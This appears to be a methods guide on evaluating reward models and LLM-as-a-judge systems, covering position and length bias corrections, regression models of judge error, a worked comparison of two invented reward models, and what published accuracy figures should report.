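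The effect on a whole test set can be large. Suppose a judge's corrected gaps in favour of the preferred answer follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives 72% accuracy on all pairs. With the same offset and filter, the results are:

| | Coverage | Accuracy on the kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, winner always first | 75% | 96% |
| No correction, winner always second | 51% | 45% |
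| No correction, random order | 63% | 75% |
| Correction before the filter | 57% | 82% |

Randomizing the order removes the extreme results, but the filter still keeps the wrong pairs. Correcting before filtering would give about 80% accuracy at the same 63% coverage.

The correction should also come before the breakdown by preference strength. A position offset mostly reverses verdicts on close pairs, so an uncorrected judge would look bad at ranking close answers when its errors actually come from the order of the answers. The filter comes last because it keeps different pairs for each model, and the breakdown should compare models on the same pairs.

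*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open-weight judges on three benchmarks. In all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, averaging the probabilities from both orders before measuring confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than using a single order. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the chance that a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 70% to 78%, but some of the other gains were tiny. Using agreement between the two verdicts as the confidence did worse than a single order in 11 of the 12 combinations, probably because the verdicts can only agree or disagree.

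They also give a simple rule for choosing the threshold. On a set of labelled pairs, the team keeps as many verdicts as it can while

(errors among the kept verdicts + 1) / number of kept verdicts ≤ target error rate

For a 10% target and 300 kept verdicts, the rule allows 29 errors. Over 1,000 random splits of each benchmark, the error rate on new pairs averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%. The rule assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones.

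These methods need the judge's probabilities, and reading them too early can distort the position check. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs on which a judge began its answer with something other than a verdict. Verdicts read from the first token's probabilities changed when the responses were swapped on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished writing. Accuracy moved by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so it would usually not reveal the problem. The evaluator should measure the offset by reading verdicts the same way the team will.

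### From crossed tables to one regression

Splitting 1,000 pairs by three preference strengths, two orders and three length classes at once leaves only about 56 pairs in each of the 18 cells. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 12 points for each cell and 17 points for the difference between two cells. Even if the true accuracy were 70% in every cell, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would differ by about 22 points on average.

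A logistic regression uses all the pairs to estimate each effect. One version is

log-odds of a right verdict = α + b × h + β × (L⁺ − L⁻)

Here α has a separate value for each preference strength, so the regression doesn't assume equal steps between the grades. The variable h is 1 if the preferred answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. L⁺ and L⁻ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, in hundreds of words. The regression uses the verdicts from before the position correction, since averaging both orders removes the effect that b measures.

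Suppose the fit gives b = 0.5 and β = 0.1. For two answers of equal length, the coefficients imply these accuracies:

| Preference strength | α | Winner first | Winner second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 2.2 | 93.7% | 84.6% |
| Better | 1.2 | 84.6% | 66.8% |
| Slightly better | 0.4 | 71.1% | 47.5% |

Moving the winner from the second slot to the first adds 2b = 1.0 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by 2.7. This raises accuracy by 9 percentage points on the clearest pairs and 24 on the closest. Making the winner 1,000 words longer would have the same effect, because each extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the log-odds.

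With 1,000 pairs split evenly between the orders, b has a margin of error of about 0.14. At 70% accuracy, this corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about 6 percentage points between the two orders, compared with 17 points for two cells. Resampling by prompt gives a safer interval.

This precision depends on assuming that order has the same effect at every strength and length. The evaluator can check this assumption by adding a term that lets b differ between strengths. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends keeping such a term if it improves predictions on data left out of the fit. For several judges with few pairs each, the guide suggests partial pooling, which pulls each judge's estimate towards the group's average.

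According to the guide, effects between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds are commonly treated as too small to matter. An effect of 0.18 raises a 50% chance to 54.5%. That may be negligible on a leaderboard, but Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning exploited a small remaining position bias, so the range should depend on the intended use. The guide's examples all use simulated data, so they show how to fit the models but not how large the effects are in real judges. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also favour this kind of explicit statistical model in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

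### Why length effects need human labels

The regression can estimate a length effect because it includes human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's verdicts alone aren't enough if every answer has its own unknown quality. Suppose the verdicts imply that a long answer scores 1.0 higher than a short one. The long answer may be better by 1.0, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 1.0 for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help show which was right. Position doesn't have this problem, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

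A correction fitted without human labels has to assume how quality and length are related, and it usually assumes they are unrelated. On SummEval's news summaries, where people rated longer summaries higher, such a correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. A correction fitted to human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark.

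One solution is to have the judge compare versions of the same content at two lengths. Another is to apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the original scores do. In tests by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, this rule never applied a harmful correction when it had ten or more trusted comparisons. But it missed many useful corrections, applying only 59% of them with 40 comparisons.

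Length effects also vary too much between judges for an estimate from one to be applied to another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that they differ between model families. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), using a different measure, found almost no length effect in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but it warns against generalising from the single set of instructions it tested.

### A joint model of position, length and severity

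Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine comparisons and ratings in one model. For comparisons, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B are

θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B

where θ is the ability of the language model that wrote the answer, γ is the position offset and λ is the judge's favouritism towards that language model. In their analysis of real data, they add a term for length and let the position offset differ between judges. For ratings, the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 are

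θ − δ − α − τ_k

where δ is the prompt's difficulty, α is the judge's severity and τ_k is the threshold for that score. Severity affects both answers in a comparison equally and cancels, so only ratings can reveal it.

They fitted the model to GPT-4's comparisons and ratings on MT-Bench. The length effect was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, so an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win about 54% of the time. The position offset was −0.165, which favours the answer shown second. Its printed interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign may be a misprint, because an interval from −0.253 to −0.076 would be symmetric around the estimate. The results table does not include an estimate of severity.

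The model also estimates that GPT-4 favours language models from its own family by 0.411. If GPT-4 was the only judge, we can't tell from its verdicts whether it favours those models or they are better, for the same reason we can't separate length from quality. The paper reports variation between judges, which would require more than one, but doesn't name the judges it compared.

Correcting for these effects reversed the order of about 10% of the pairs of language models. Katoch and colleagues don't show that the new ranking agrees better with people, and they say such validation is still missing at scale. In simulations with 30 models, six ways of scheduling comparisons and three mixes of ratings and comparisons, their method recovered the true ranking from fewer judgments than simple averages needed in almost all settings. But simulations can't show whether real judges have the simulated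 biases.

The model assumes that each language model has one ability for all tasks, and that if its longer answers are better than its shorter ones, length is the only reason. It is designed for leaderboards. The simpler regression is enough for testing a reward model on labelled pairs.

### A report form for two models

Here is a completed form for two invented reward models with equal headline accuracy. Model J is a pointwise scorer and model K is a pairwise judge. Three figures separated by slashes are for "much better", "better" and "slightly better" pairs, in that order.

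| Field | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | J-1, fixed weights, no sampling | K-2, accessed 3 September 2026, temperature 0, prompt attached |
| How it gives a verdict | Difference between two separate scores | Probability of its verdict after written reasoning |
| Test pairs | 1,000, one per prompt, answers from six models | Same |
| Labels | One annotator per pair; a second agreed on 92 / 70 / 57% | Same |
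| Tie rule | Half credit; no ties occurred | Same |
| **Headline accuracy** | **72.0% ± 2.8** | **72.0% ± 2.8** |
| Position correction | Not needed | Average of the scores from both orders |
| Uncorrected accuracy, winner first / second | Not applicable | 78% / 62% |
| Uncorrected position consistency | Not applicable | 74% |
| Accuracy by strength (200 / 300 / 500 pairs) | 95.0 / 78.0 / 59.2% | 84.0 / 74.0 / 66.0% |
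| Pairs that only this model ranks correctly | 28 / 46 / 66 | 6 / 34 / 100 |
| Accuracy, winner longer / shorter (550 / 450 pairs) | 82.0% / 59.8% | 73.1% / 70.7% |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 88% | 77% |
| Pairs kept at 50% coverage | 185 / 180 / 135 | 120 / 150 / 230 |
| Accuracy if three reviewers judge the other half | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy reweighted to the team's policy (5 / 15 / 80%) | 63.8% | 68.1% |
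| Finds the best of four policy answers (400 prompts) | 49% | 41% |
| Prompts where only this model finds the best answer | 92 | 60 |
| Runs needed for best-of-4 | 4 | 12 |
| Versions tried before this test | One | Four prompts, compared on separate pairs |

The team should choose model J for best-of-4 selection. It finds the best answer 8 percentage points more often, with a paired 95% interval of 2 to 14 points, and needs a third as many runs. J is much less accurate when the better answer is shorter, and a larger N would give it more long answers to overrate, so the team should repeat the test before increasing N.

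The direct test on four answers matters more here than accuracy on pairs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but mostly because answers to the same prompts tended to score higher on both. Among answers to a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised agreement on which of two answers was better from 67.6% to 88.2%, without any improvement on the harder comparisons.

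A pairwise judge can do better or worse at this job than one that scores each answer separately. In the same study, GPT-5 was much better at choosing between two answers when it compared them directly, mainly because separate scores often tied. But in a small test with four answers, separate scoring achieved 80% of the possible improvement, while comparing every pair achieved 69%.

Model K is the better choice for labelling training pairs. Of the pairs from the team's policy, 80% are close, and when accuracy is reweighted to match, K scores 4.3 points higher. The paired interval runs from 0.2 to 8.4 points, so the evidence is modest. K also has a much smaller length effect, so its labels are less likely to teach the policy to write longer answers. The team needs to run K in both orders, because the figures on the form depend on that correction.

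**Sending uncertain cases to people.** Model J is better here because its gaps show more clearly which verdicts need review. With 500 reviews each, people raise J's total accuracy by 5 points and K's by 1.5. The form shows that K gains less because it sends more clear pairs to people. At 50% coverage, K sends 80 of the 200 clearest pairs, while J sends 15.

This result needs another test before it can be applied to best-of-4. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 gave the top score to more than one answer on 99% of prompts, so the gap between its two highest scores was almost useless for choosing which prompts to review. Reviewing the quarter of prompts with the smallest gaps achieved 5% of the gain from an ideal choice of prompts. Asking GPT-5 for a range around each score and reviewing the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26%.

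### When to distrust a published accuracy

Some omissions make an accuracy almost impossible to interpret, even if the evaluator did everything else well.

An evaluation of any model that reads two answers together should report results for both answer orders, even if the model is a strong judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers were swapped.

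**Ties and coverage.** *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy with ties included, accuracy on the decided pairs, and the share of pairs decided. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a reported accuracy of 88% describes all the pairs or only the half on which the model was confident.

Readers need to know whether the test answers resemble those the reward model will judge, and who or what decided which answer was better. If a language model supplied the labels, the evaluator should also report how often it agreed with people and on how many pairs. Suppose a reward model matches 72% of 1,000 such labels, and the labeller matched people on 90% of 200 pairs. If their errors are independent, the reward model's estimated accuracy against human labels is 77.5%. The margin of error is 3.5 points if it includes only the uncertainty from the 1,000 test pairs,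 and 4.5 points if it also includes the uncertainty from the 200 pairs used to check the labeller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends including both sources of uncertainty, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to state which ones an interval covers.

Readers need the number of prompts to judge how precise an accuracy of 72% is, and the breakdown by preference strength to judge whether it is a poor result on clear pairs or a good result on close ones.

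"Corrected for position bias" is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the correction method and the data used to estimate the offset. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated an offset of +0.05 on factual answers, while *BayesJudge* found a strong bias towards the second position on news summaries, with a position parameter β of −2.35. The two papers also used different methods, but a team that applied the first offset to summaries would have corrected almost none of the bias.

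A reader can't judge how much picking the best version on the test pairs may have inflated the accuracy unless the evaluator reports how many versions they tried.

If a report omits the model version or prompt, its accuracy figure may be right, but nobody can check it. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting form for language-model judges that includes both, along with the date of access, sampling settings, scoring function and cost.
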